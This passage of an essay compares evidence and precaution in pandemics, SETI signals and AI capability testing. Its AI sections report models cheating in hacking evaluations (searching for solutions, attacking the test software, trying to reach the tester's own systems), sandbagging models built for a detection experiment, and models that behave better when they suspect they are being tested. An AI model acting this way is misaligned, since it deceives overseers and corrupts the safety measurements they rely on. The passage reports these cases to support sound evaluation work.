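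AI testers have to make the same kind of choice. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025, the model partly stopped working as intended. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the model began to answer some questions after one short step of reasoning, where it had previously carried out long searches, and that it scored below an older model on those questions. Counting such scores makes the model look safer than discarding them does.

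Douglas is right that nobody can produce a probability free of such choices, but scientists can disclose them and say how much different choices would change the answer. If scientists build their own view of the costs into a phrase such as "no evidence of danger" or "a strong possibility" without saying so, the person who has to decide can't separate the evidence from the advice. American health officials in 1976 provide an example.

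### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 an influenza virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic turned up among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed; David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time. Blood tests showed that the virus had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities. On 10 March the government's advisory committee on immunisation recommended vaccinating the whole population, because people under 50 had no antibodies and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next influenza season.

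Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how the government had reached its decision on swine flu. They interviewed the people involved and published their findings in *The Swine Flu Affair*. According to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, most members of the committee had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not say so at the meeting.

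Under the rule, a precaution is worthwhile at a probability of 20 per cent if it would avoid a loss more than four times its needless cost, and at 2 per cent if the loss is more than 49 times the cost. The programme's budget was $137 million, so the loss avoided would have to exceed about $550 million at 20 per cent and $6.7 billion at 2 per cent. The 1918 pandemic had killed some 450,000 Americans. Preventing a tenth as many deaths would have been worth more than $6.7 billion even at $150,000 a life. If money were the only consideration, even the most sceptical member of the committee could have voted for the programme. Sencer made much the same case in his memorandum to his superiors, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

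The pandemic never came. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and its monitoring system found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. Later studies put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and Califano dismissed Sencer the following February. Some CDC staff had foreseen the damage to the agency's reputation, but the budget did not account for it.

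A precaution with a 10 per cent chance of being needed will usually turn out to be unnecessary, so that outcome doesn't prove the decision was wrong. Sencer and Millar accepted that the decision to start vaccinations was open to serious question, but held that when lives are at risk, officials should prefer doing too much to doing too little.

Neustadt and Fineberg's more specific complaint, in a later chapter, *Reflections*, was that Sencer had presented making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision with one deadline. Only the manufacturing was urgent, because the vaccine grew in fertilised hens' eggs and producers were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have restarted for months. The injections could have waited for a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, a committee member from the University of Washington, kept asking what evidence would make the government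 stop and store the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him.

Sencer's staff dismissed the idea of storing the vaccine until a new outbreak, partly because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, and influenza can cross a city in that time and a country soon afterwards. They also saw a political risk in having to explain, during a pandemic, why the vaccine was still in storage. Some sceptical state officials later insisted that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, but this was never tested.

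Alexander's approach still looks better. The memorandum estimated that the programme would cost $134 million, including $100 million to manufacture the vaccine, but practically all of the medical risk came from injecting it. Manufacturing and injection each had their own *C*, and the evidence from Fort Dix could easily have justified making the vaccine without justifying its use. Delaying injections would have led to more deaths if the virus had returned. The number would have depended on how quickly the states could vaccinate, which the government could have investigated over the summer.

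Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, made matters worse by refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. They were proud of refusing and regarded such figures as unscientific, but it left them with no estimate to lower as months passed without another outbreak. Suppose the chance had been 10 per cent in March, and that a real pandemic strain had a 75 per cent chance of causing another outbreak somewhere by August. Five months without one would then have cut the chance of a pandemic to under 3 per cent. In August, as in March, President Gerald Ford knew only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

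Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that doctors would ever like giving probabilities to politicians. They recommended asking the experts Alexander's question before the decision instead: what evidence would make you change course, and what would you then do?

### Ebola, 2014

WHO made the opposite mistake in West Africa. The Ebola outbreak began in December 2013, and Guinea and Liberia identified the virus the following March. According to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a study of the aid effort in Liberia, the outbreak met the legal criteria for an international emergency (PHEIC) that same month. WHO called the outbreak unprecedented at a press conference in April, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned repeatedly about it. The Director-General did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, when more than 1,000 people had died, according to PBS's *Ebola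 Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO*.

WHO's governing board later asked for an independent inquiry. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays", caused partly by reliance on a base rate that no longer applied. People expected the outbreak to stay small and in one place, as earlier Ebola outbreaks had, although it had reached cities and crossed borders. Several other causes concerned the consequences of a false alarm. Officials feared confronting governments and damaging weak economies, and they remembered the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009.

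The fear of economic harm was reasonable. Once WHO did declare an emergency, more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what it had recommended, which hurt the affected countries and kept out needed staff and supplies. The rules also gave WHO no milder option than a full emergency. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel recommended an intermediate level of alert. A less disruptive alert has a smaller *C*, so officials can justify it on weaker evidence.

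The best estimate of the harm from delay comes from *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* (Kellerborg, Brouwer and van Baal, 2020), which simulated the epidemic in Sierra Leone with the international response starting four weeks earlier. In the model, the earlier response prevented 8,835 deaths and saved $203 million, nearly all of it in the future earnings of people who would otherwise have died. The middle half of the simulations ranged from 3,766 to 16,316 deaths prevented. The estimated number of deaths prevented is high compared with the 11,310 deaths that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone reported in total, partly because the model includes unrecorded infections.

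The model is limited evidence about the declaration for two reasons. It attributes the whole decline in transmission after 1 October to the response, though frightened people were also changing their behaviour. And 1 October was almost eight weeks after the declaration, so an earlier declaration would have saved lives only if aid had also arrived sooner. Still, even a small fraction of the estimated benefit would outweigh a good deal of lost trade.

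The influence of 2009 on 2014 suggests that a false alarm makes officials slower to raise the next one and the public slower to believe it. *C* should include this harm as well as the money, though the simple formula doesn't make that clear. Waiting for certainty wouldn't solve the problem, because missing an epidemic also damages an agency's credibility. But if the numbers show that an alarm will probably prove needless, officials have reason to say so when they raise it.

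### Three AI releases

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy still required stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic had shown this for the previous model but could not yet do so for Opus 4, so it applied the protections and continued testing.

A precaution needs very little evidence to justify it when it is moderately priced, ready in advance and reversible. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 fit this description. The company ran additional AI systems that read users' questions and the model's answers and blocked those that might help with weapons. It described the extra computing as moderate and warned that the filters would sometimes stop legitimate requests. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers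 that held it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing while the previous model was current, because it expected to need these measures soon. It said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold for requiring them.

Further testing did not settle the matter. In April 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, still said it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed the basic biological weapons threshold. It also explains that Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold once the company has adequate safeguards in place. This is sensible if the only decision is whether to release the model, but it deprives governments and other developers of the estimate of *p* they would need for their own decisions.

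OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It applied its "High" biological safeguards although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. The test results were mixed. On ten questions that depended on finding obscure research, the agent got four right, where OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged one and a half. On a set of hard virology questions it did no better than o3. Experts who tried it thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could delay a moderately experienced user by months.

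OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements could take a model past it even if each one looked minor. This is a sound use of a base rate, and it avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before it. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the decision as an example for other developers.

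The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some for expert review, which will have inconvenienced biologists with innocent questions. As with Opus 4, nobody found out whether the safeguards were necessary. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, gave its reasoning version the same rating, and repeated that it lacked definitive evidence. "High" is the name of a capability level, so a reader who sees only the rating can mistake it for a claim that OpenAI had detected that level of capability. OpenAI had said only that it would act as though the model had reached it. A developer can prevent this confusion by publishing what it believes separately from what it has decided to do.

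There was little doubt about what Claude Mythos Preview could do. In Anthropic's tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks and stated that its policy did not require it to hold the model back. It still gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for use in defence. Before that, it had for the first time delayed wide internal use of an early version, waiting 24 hours while staff checked how the model behaved. A small suspicion is enough to justify such a delay, because little is lost by waiting a day.

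Restricting the release was a greater sacrifice, because Anthropic gave up sales to the general public and everyone outside the programme went without a model that was also far better at ordinary work. Later in 2026 Anthropic replaced the restriction with a less burdensome precaution when it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, without those blocks, went to a small number of trusted partners.

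Nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented. In 1976 it became clear that the vaccinations had been needless, because the virus did not appear among the unvaccinated either. But if no one uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the safeguards may have worked, or no one may have intended to try. Developers can therefore seldom check their estimates of *L* against experience, and a company that wants to stop paying for safeguards can always point out that nothing has happened.

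Five days before it published the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic amended its policy to make clear that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. This allowed it to act on a danger it had written no rule for. It also means the company chooses *C* and *L* itself for such dangers, and outsiders learn its threshold for action only when it acts.

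## Ruling out ordinary explanations

A likelihood ratio depends on how often something ordinary would produce the same evidence, and investigators mostly learn this by looking for ordinary causes. A team with a candidate detection therefore spends its time trying to explain it away. Astronomers and health officials do this mainly to avoid accepting a candidate too soon. AI testers need to do it too, but they also have to check whether a test has failed to reveal a capability the model has.

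### The signal from Proxima Centauri

BLC1 got through the filters partly because the observations were designed to study flares on Proxima Centauri, not to search for aliens. The telescope therefore spent 30 minutes at a time on the star and only five on each comparison source. Most of those sources were quasars, which emit strong radio waves that add noise. Sheikh and colleagues calculated that the same signal would stand out only a third as clearly in the comparison observations. BLC1 averaged about 18 times the noise level, so it would have averaged about 6 times the noise there, and the software that Smith and colleagues used ignored anything below 10. The automatic filter could have missed BLC1 in the comparison observations even if it was present.

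The team therefore went through all nine comparison observations by eye, correcting for the drift in frequency. Eight showed no signal. The ninth showed a very faint one at almost the right frequency, but it wasn't drifting, and the team called it inconclusive.

Several more checks made BLC1 look stronger. The equipment logs were normal. Neither the observatory nor the Australian regulator had any transmitter on record at that frequency, which lies in a band reserved for aircraft. The team calculated the drift that a cyclist, a car on the nearby highway, an aeroplane, a satellite or a distant space probe would have produced, and none matched the signal. A vehicle or aircraft moving fast enough to produce the drift would have been gone long before the five hours were up, and one slow enough to stay would have produced too little drift. Signals from satellites that stayed in view long enough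 would have had drifts that changed too quickly, and the space probes were in the wrong part of the sky and had the wrong drift rates. The motions of Proxima Centauri's planets, however, could have produced a drift of about the right size.

But a team can only rule out the explanations it has thought of, and it was hard to exclude an electronic device whose frequency drifted. Such devices usually drift too little or too erratically to be mistaken for a transmitter on a distant planet, but there are so many of them that one might drift in the right way.

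Earlier searches had relied mainly on observing the star again. When Sheikh and colleagues did so, they found nothing near the frequency, even after five days on the original schedule. This ruled out a permanent beacon but not much else, because an alien transmitter and a faulty device would both be silent once turned off.

The team found the answer by looking for BLC1 in the rest of that week's recordings and in about 7,000 archived observations. They found five fainter signals like it on other days, at almost the same frequency. Three were clearly present when the telescope was pointing away from its target.

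The team then searched other frequencies at the time of the original signal for related signals, which should each drift in proportion to their frequency if a single drifting source produces them. The search found 111 matches, all of which the software had already discarded as interference. Of these, 36 had the same shape as BLC1, and a further search found 27 mirror images that drifted the opposite way. All 63 also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star.

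When signals mix in imperfect electronics, they can create new signals at the sums and differences of their frequencies, and of multiples of those frequencies, an effect called intermodulation. The frequencies of BLC1 and three of the look-alikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, differed by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, the frequency a common 2-megahertz clock chip would produce if it ran very slightly fast. On other days, these look-alikes were present whenever there was a signal at 982 megahertz and absent whenever there wasn't.

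This still left BLC1's strangest feature unexplained, which was that it vanished whenever the telescope turned away. The look-alikes varied in strength between observations, and there may have been hundreds of them. With so many, one could easily fade at the right moments by chance, and the software was designed to pick out signals that did. The effect is the same as running 50 tests and reporting only the one that came out positive.

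Nobody identified the device responsible. Sheikh and colleagues left that for later because they only needed to know whether the signal came from Earth. They turned their investigation into a ten-step checklist for future signals, from checking the equipment logs to making new observations with other instruments. They also warned against saving storage space by keeping only the data close to each interesting signal, because the evidence that settled this case lay far from 982 megahertz, among signals the software had rejected.

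### Two outbreaks that were not what they seemed

In March 2006 a laboratory worker at a New Hampshire hospital had been coughing for three weeks, in fits that ended in vomiting. These symptoms are typical of whooping cough, or pertussis, and a rapid test for the bacterium's DNA came back positive. Fifteen colleagues with respiratory symptoms then tested positive or borderline, and in May the hospital began screening its whole staff for symptoms. By June it had 134 suspected cases, 98 based on a test result and 36 on symptoms alone.

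The response took a lot of resources. According to CDC's *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis*, the hospital tested and treated 978 sick employees and sent them home until their results came back negative. It gave preventive antibiotics to 1,311 contacts and vaccinated 4,524 staff in a week.

The standard check is to grow the pertussis bacterium from a patient's specimen. This takes one to two weeks, but a positive culture is conclusive. The hospital sent off 192 specimens, and none grew it. Culture misses many real infections, detecting at most 56 per cent of cases early in the illness and fewer later or after antibiotics, and only 27 of the 134 suspected cases had provided a specimen. Even so, if all 27 had been infected and culture could detect only one infection in five, the chance of all 27 testing negative would have been about 1 in 400, assuming nothing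 had spoiled the whole batch.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. CDC retested 111 of the original DNA samples, looking for two genetic sequences instead of one. Only one sample was positive for both. Blood tests on 39 unvaccinated suspected cases found one with clearly raised antibodies. A fifth of the suspected cases who were interviewed had never had a cough. No infant in the hospital or the surrounding community had caught the disease.

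The hospital's mistake was mostly to neglect base rates. A patient with a positive test was much more likely to have pertussis if they had been coughing violently for three weeks than if they had a cold. Two specimens appeared to contain *Bordetella holmesii*, a relative of the pertussis bacterium that also carries the DNA sequence the hospital's test detected. CDC did not establish what had made the other patients ill.

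A real first case doesn't prove that there is an outbreak either. In Tennessee in 2004, culture confirmed pertussis in a five-week-old baby, and officials began testing people with symptoms. The rapid test was positive for 43 of them, only two of whom had been coughing for two weeks or more. Blood tests suggested that a few had been infected, but of 284 specimens, only the baby's grew the bacterium.

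Repeating a test can't expose an error that is already in the sample. *Pseudo-Outbreak of Bordetella parapertussis Caused by Contaminated Swabs in the Netherlands* (Flipse, Tromp and colleagues, 2022) traced a run of positive results at a Dutch hospital to batches of swabs that carried the bacterium before use.

Investigators in Panzi, a remote district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had far less to work with. On 29 November 2024 the country's health ministry alerted WHO to deaths there from an unknown cause. WHO's *Undiagnosed disease* (2024), a bulletin of 8 December, reported 406 people with fever, cough, headache and similar symptoms since late October, of whom 31 had died. Just over half of the 406 were children under five, and all those severely ill were malnourished. The province had no working laboratory, so teams sent samples to Kinshasa, two days away by road. The number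 of deaths was also uncertain. *Mystery Disease X Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a review of the outbreak, reports that local authorities put it at about 143 for November alone.

WHO listed measles, influenza, COVID-19, other causes of pneumonia, malaria and a complication of *E. coli* infection as possible causes, and warned that more than one disease might be involved. Tests confirmed this: 55 of 88 rapid malaria tests were positive, and other samples contained influenza and other common respiratory viruses. By 16 December the count had risen to 891 cases and 48 deaths, according to TravelHealthPro's *Acute respiratory infections complicated by malaria in DRC* (2024). Later that month, Scientific American (2024) reported WHO's conclusion that the disease was probably a combination of seasonal respiratory infections and malaria, made worse by malnutrition.

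This explanation is less certain than the one for BLC1. Malaria is common in Panzi, so many people there would test positive whatever had made them ill, and nobody had figures for how much respiratory illness was normal at that time of year. A case definition that included fever and cough would also inevitably cover patients with different illnesses. But known diseases could explain the deaths, particularly in a district where food had become much scarcer since April, and the laboratories had found no sign of a new pathogen.

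### AI results that are too high

An AI model can do well on a test because it has already seen the answers in its training data, which includes huge amounts of text from the internet. Testers can check for this by giving the model a small hint and seeing whether it recites details it couldn't have worked out. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repairs, after every leading model it probed in this way reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. Writing new questions and keeping them private is better protection.

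Lenient grading has a similar effect. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 coding tasks from real projects. The model's work passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR's staff read the passing work and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Automatic grading can also be too harsh. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench repair tasks that one of its models had often failed, and found that nearly 60 per cent had faults that could cause a correct solution to fail. Experts would find either problem by reading a sample of both passes and failures.

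Models also cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for this in its hacking exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to get the answer by forbidden means, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking the software that ran the test. Asking the models about it was unreliable, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

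AISI looks for cheating by having a second AI model review each attempt, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes any capability result. As far as it knows, none of its published results includes a successful cheat, though it acknowledges that better models may be harder to catch. Cheating can also be evidence of what a model can do. AISI once set a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, but a tester who only recorded a zero would have missed what it showed about the model's hacking ability.

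Overestimates of a threat are hardest to correct when they come from tests that are easier than the real task. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered about 44 per cent of a set of difficult written questions on laboratory virology, twice the average score of the expert virologists who took the same test. The obvious check is to have people do the laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) and five in the internet-only group (about 7 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. So few finished that the trial can't rule out that the models help, but it shows that a model's high score on written questions is weak evidence that a novice could succeed in the laboratory.

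### AI results that are too low

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. "Elicitation" is the work of bringing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, better instructions or more time. Testers can check for this problem by increasing the effort and seeing whether the score rises. In early 2026 AISI published tests in which models attacked simulated networks, and found that raising the limit on generated text from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved results by up to 59 per cent. Performance had not levelled off at the higher limit, so the scores are a minimum for the models' ability, and an attacker with more money could get further.

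A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". It is hard to study because nobody knows which models are doing it, so AISI created some for an experiment it published in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team couldn't do so reliably. When a model imitated a weaker one well enough, the team couldn't distinguish it from a model that really was weaker.

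Further training worked much better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to bring the sandbagging models to full performance. The same training may also improve an honest model, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for a claim to have detected a dangerous capability, because an attacker who could train the model would get the higher performance either way.

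### Models that recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes two ways this can spoil a result. A model may underperform on a test of ability or, on a test of conduct, behave better than it otherwise would. Most measurements so far concern conduct.

The highest figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

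The 96 per cent figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic came closer to measuring that when it examined the model's internal activity for signs that it treated a situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. It found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how the awareness altered the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

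Researchers can investigate this by changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing how it behaves. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described such an experiment in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He reported that the model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness and less when they increased it. The ordinary test had therefore made the model look safer than it was. Hobbhahn also reported that awareness had risen from 1 or 2 per cent in one model to 20.6 per cent in later experimental ones. These figures don't form a single trend with Anthropic's 43 per cent and AISI's 96 per cent, because they come from different measurements.

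A model that suspected a test 96 per cent of the time might still behave in tests as it does in ordinary use, if it was just as suspicious in both. Testers therefore need to know whether it can tell tests from ordinary use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an openly available model. The classifier also correctly labelled existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that they look artificial to the model. To make its tests more realistic, AISI places models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models could distinguish such scenarios from real use.

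Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to rule out evaluation awareness. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, points to a case in which a Mythos model acted on this awareness without mentioning it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A tester who reports a low score therefore needs evidence that the model performed as well as it could, though none of this shows that leading models are hiding dangerous abilities.

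### What a gap in testing does

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models what happens when tests cover some levels of danger better than others. The model places AI systems on a single scale of danger. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which depends on how many good tests the evaluators have for it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has revealed. The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

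If the rate is constant, the chance of having missed a crossing is

*e^(−detection rate × distance past the threshold)*

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. At a detection rate of 0.5 per level, the chance that the tests still haven't revealed the crossing when AI reaches level 10 is *e*^(−2.5), or about 8 per cent. The estimate trails the true level by about two levels. At four times that detection rate, it trails by half a level, and there is almost no chance that the tests will still have missed the crossing by level 10.

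Now suppose the evaluators have few tests for anything above level 6, so the rate there drops to 0.1. The weaker set of tests then has a 41 per cent chance of missing the crossing, and the stronger set has a 9 per cent chance. If the threshold is at level 8, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time. If no tests cover a range of levels that includes the threshold, nobody can detect the crossing until AI has passed through the whole range.

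Such a gap could easily develop if a company builds good tests early and then spends less on harder ones as competition increases. Its estimates would be fairly accurate for years and gain everyone's confidence, then fall behind just as the models became dangerous. Bova and his co-authors recommend dividing the effort between tests slightly above the current level, which help evaluators see the trend towards the threshold, and tests around the threshold itself, which help them prepare for a sudden jump.

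The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody can yet work out real detection rates from published tests. Leaving out false positives is a more serious simplification. The estimate relies on the single highest result, so one score inflated by leaked questions could put a harmless model over the threshold. Evaluators would have to check high scores for contamination, lenient grading and cheating before using the method.

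### Which mistake to guard against

Nearly every step in the search for BLC1 was a way to reject a signal. This suits astronomy because a false announcement would embarrass the field, while discarding a real transmission would be a great loss but harm nobody, and someone might detect it again later. Health officials have to worry about both kinds of mistake, as the needless antibiotics in New Hampshire and the late response to Ebola showed.

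An AI developer that copied the astronomers' habits would find it dangerously easy to dismiss warnings from its own tests. Contaminated questions, lenient grading and unrealistic tasks are legitimate reasons to discount a high score, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to find one. Bova and his co-authors say one barrier to effective testing is that evaluators dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the decision.

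Developers can guard against this by checking low scores as thoroughly as high ones. Before reporting that a model lacks an ability, they can raise its budget, train it on a few correct examples and compare how it behaves when it is and isn't aware of being tested. They can also test the evaluation team, as AISI did, by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the team finds it. If the team regularly finds hidden abilities, it has some grounds for trusting a negative result. Otherwise, it needs better tests before it clears a model.

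## Getting confirmation from people outside the team

A team can look hard for ordinary explanations and still miss a mistake that affects all its checks. It may have used one faulty receiver or one batch of contaminated swabs throughout, or it may want the result too much. A second group can catch such a mistake, but only if it doesn't share the cause.

An outside check can differ from the original work in four ways that matter. Different people have no earlier conclusion to defend. Different instruments or fresh samples expose faults in the original equipment or material. A different method exposes errors in the original procedure, as when CDC tested the New Hampshire samples for two genetic sequences after the hospital had tested for only one. People with different interests don't gain or lose from the same answer.

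A second positive result is weaker evidence when both tests share a source of error. In the pneumonia example, one positive result put the probability of a dangerous pathogen at 32 per cent, and a second, fully independent positive raised it to about 96. But if contaminated samples cause half of the false alarms and the second laboratory receives the same samples, it will reproduce those false alarms however careful it is. Two positives then raise the probability only to about 47 per cent.

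### A second telescope

Astronomers can meet all four conditions fairly easily. A transmitter near one telescope is usually out of range of another a thousand kilometres away, whereas a signal from a star reaches both. If another organisation runs the second telescope, it probably uses its own software too, and its astronomers can build their reputations by finding an ordinary explanation for a signal as well as by confirming it.

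In June 1997 a SETI team at Green Bank, West Virginia, spent most of a day investigating a narrowband signal that disappeared whenever the telescope pointed elsewhere. The team normally checked such signals with a second telescope in Georgia, but that telescope was out of service. The signal came from SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun.

A second telescope can't confirm a signal that has already stopped. On 15 August 1977, Ohio State University's Big Ear telescope recorded a strong, narrow signal near the hydrogen frequency of 1,420 megahertz. It lasted 72 seconds, about as long as a fixed point in the sky takes to cross the telescope's field of view. Nobody was watching at the time. The astronomer Jerry Ehman found the signal on a computer printout some days later and wrote "Wow!" beside it.

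Big Ear had two receiving horns, which viewed the same patch of sky about three minutes apart. A steady source should have appeared in both. The signal appeared in only one, and nobody knows which because the equipment combined their outputs. The telescope covered the position again two days later, but neither that scan nor any later search has found the signal.

This rules out a steady beacon but not a transmitter that switched off, and it doesn't establish that the signal was interference. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American in *The Wow! Signal Might Not Have Been Aliens* that it is "very common to get one-off signals that one can't completely explain". The "Wow!" signal is therefore still a candidate, and the low base rate for alien transmitters still applies in full.

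Researchers can at least re-examine the record. Volunteers had kept printouts of the data from the surrounding days, which many people thought were lost, and one of them photographed more than 75,000 pages. For *Arecibo Wow! II*, Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues (2025) trained software to read the pages for the days around the detection and corrected the results by hand. They found that the observatory's clock was off by some seconds, which shifted the signal's position slightly. They also put its frequency at 1,420.726 megahertz, higher than earlier estimates, and its strength at more than 250 janskys (the standard unit of radio brightness), which Gizmodo reported as four times the previous figure.

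Méndez and colleagues think the signal probably came from a natural source in space, perhaps a small, cold cloud of hydrogen that briefly brightened. The project's earlier study, *Arecibo Wow! I* (2024), had found similar signals, about a hundred times weaker, from such clouds in observations from 2020. A magnetar, a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field, might have supplied the energy for a brighter burst.

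The reanalysis involved new people and new methods, but it had to use the old telescope's only recording of the signal. It can correct how astronomers interpret that recording, but it can't show that the telescope received something real. Observing another cloud brighten by a similar amount would be a good test of the hydrogen explanation. Meanwhile, the signal is still known as possible evidence for aliens, though nobody has confirmed that it is. In June 2026, *This mysterious radio signal has puzzled astronomers for nearly 50 years* (Rosa-Aquino, 2026) called it "one of our best pieces of evidence for aliens" while reporting the growing case for a natural source.

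### Reference laboratories and a shared sequence

Health officials confirm an unusual result by sending the sample to a reference laboratory, a specialist centre that checks other laboratories' work and keeps verified specimens of pathogens for comparison. Many reference laboratories also test other laboratories by sending them samples without saying what they contain. For influenza, national laboratories send unusual viruses to a few WHO centres in cities such as Atlanta, London and Melbourne.

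A reference laboratory uses different staff and equipment, and often different methods, and testing a fresh specimen from the patient guards against contamination of the first. But someone has to agree to send the specimens. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's network in 2007, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement under which vaccine makers help pay for the network and promise WHO a share of their products in a pandemic.

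Genetic sequencing reduces the need for samples. By 5 January 2020 a team in Shanghai led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen had sequenced the new coronavirus from Wuhan. China's health authorities had told laboratories not to publish anything about the outbreak without permission. On 11 January, with Zhang's agreement, his colleague Edward Holmes at the University of Sydney posted the sequence on a public website. The authorities released more sequences the next day.

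The usual laboratory test for a virus detects short stretches of its genetic code. Anyone who knows the code can choose the stretches, order matching fragments of DNA from a supplier, and build a test. A group at the Charité hospital in Berlin did this without the virus or any patient samples. It checked the test on synthetic genetic material and on the related SARS virus from 2003, and WHO published the instructions on 13 January. Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China the same day. Laboratories there had already found an unfamiliar coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, and could now match it to the posted sequence.

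Within weeks, laboratories in several countries were checking their own patients with tests that targeted different parts of the virus. They worked for governments that wanted to protect their own populations. A serious error in Zhang's sequence would have carried over into the first tests, but sequences from other patients soon matched his. Wide sharing also exposed bad tests. In February, American state laboratories found that a CDC kit gave positive signals on samples without the virus.

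### What access lets an AI evaluator conclude

For an AI developer, the equivalent of posting the sequence is publishing the model. Some developers do this, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But publishing a dangerous model would also give it to attackers, so a developer that finds a dangerous capability has good reason to withhold the model. Outsiders then need the developer's permission to repeat the observation, and the value of their opinion depends on what the developer lets them see.

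| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | What an ordinary customer can get it to do | What it could do without safeguards; whether release was safe, until after the fact |
| Early version | What a nearly finished model can do before release | Whether later training changed it |
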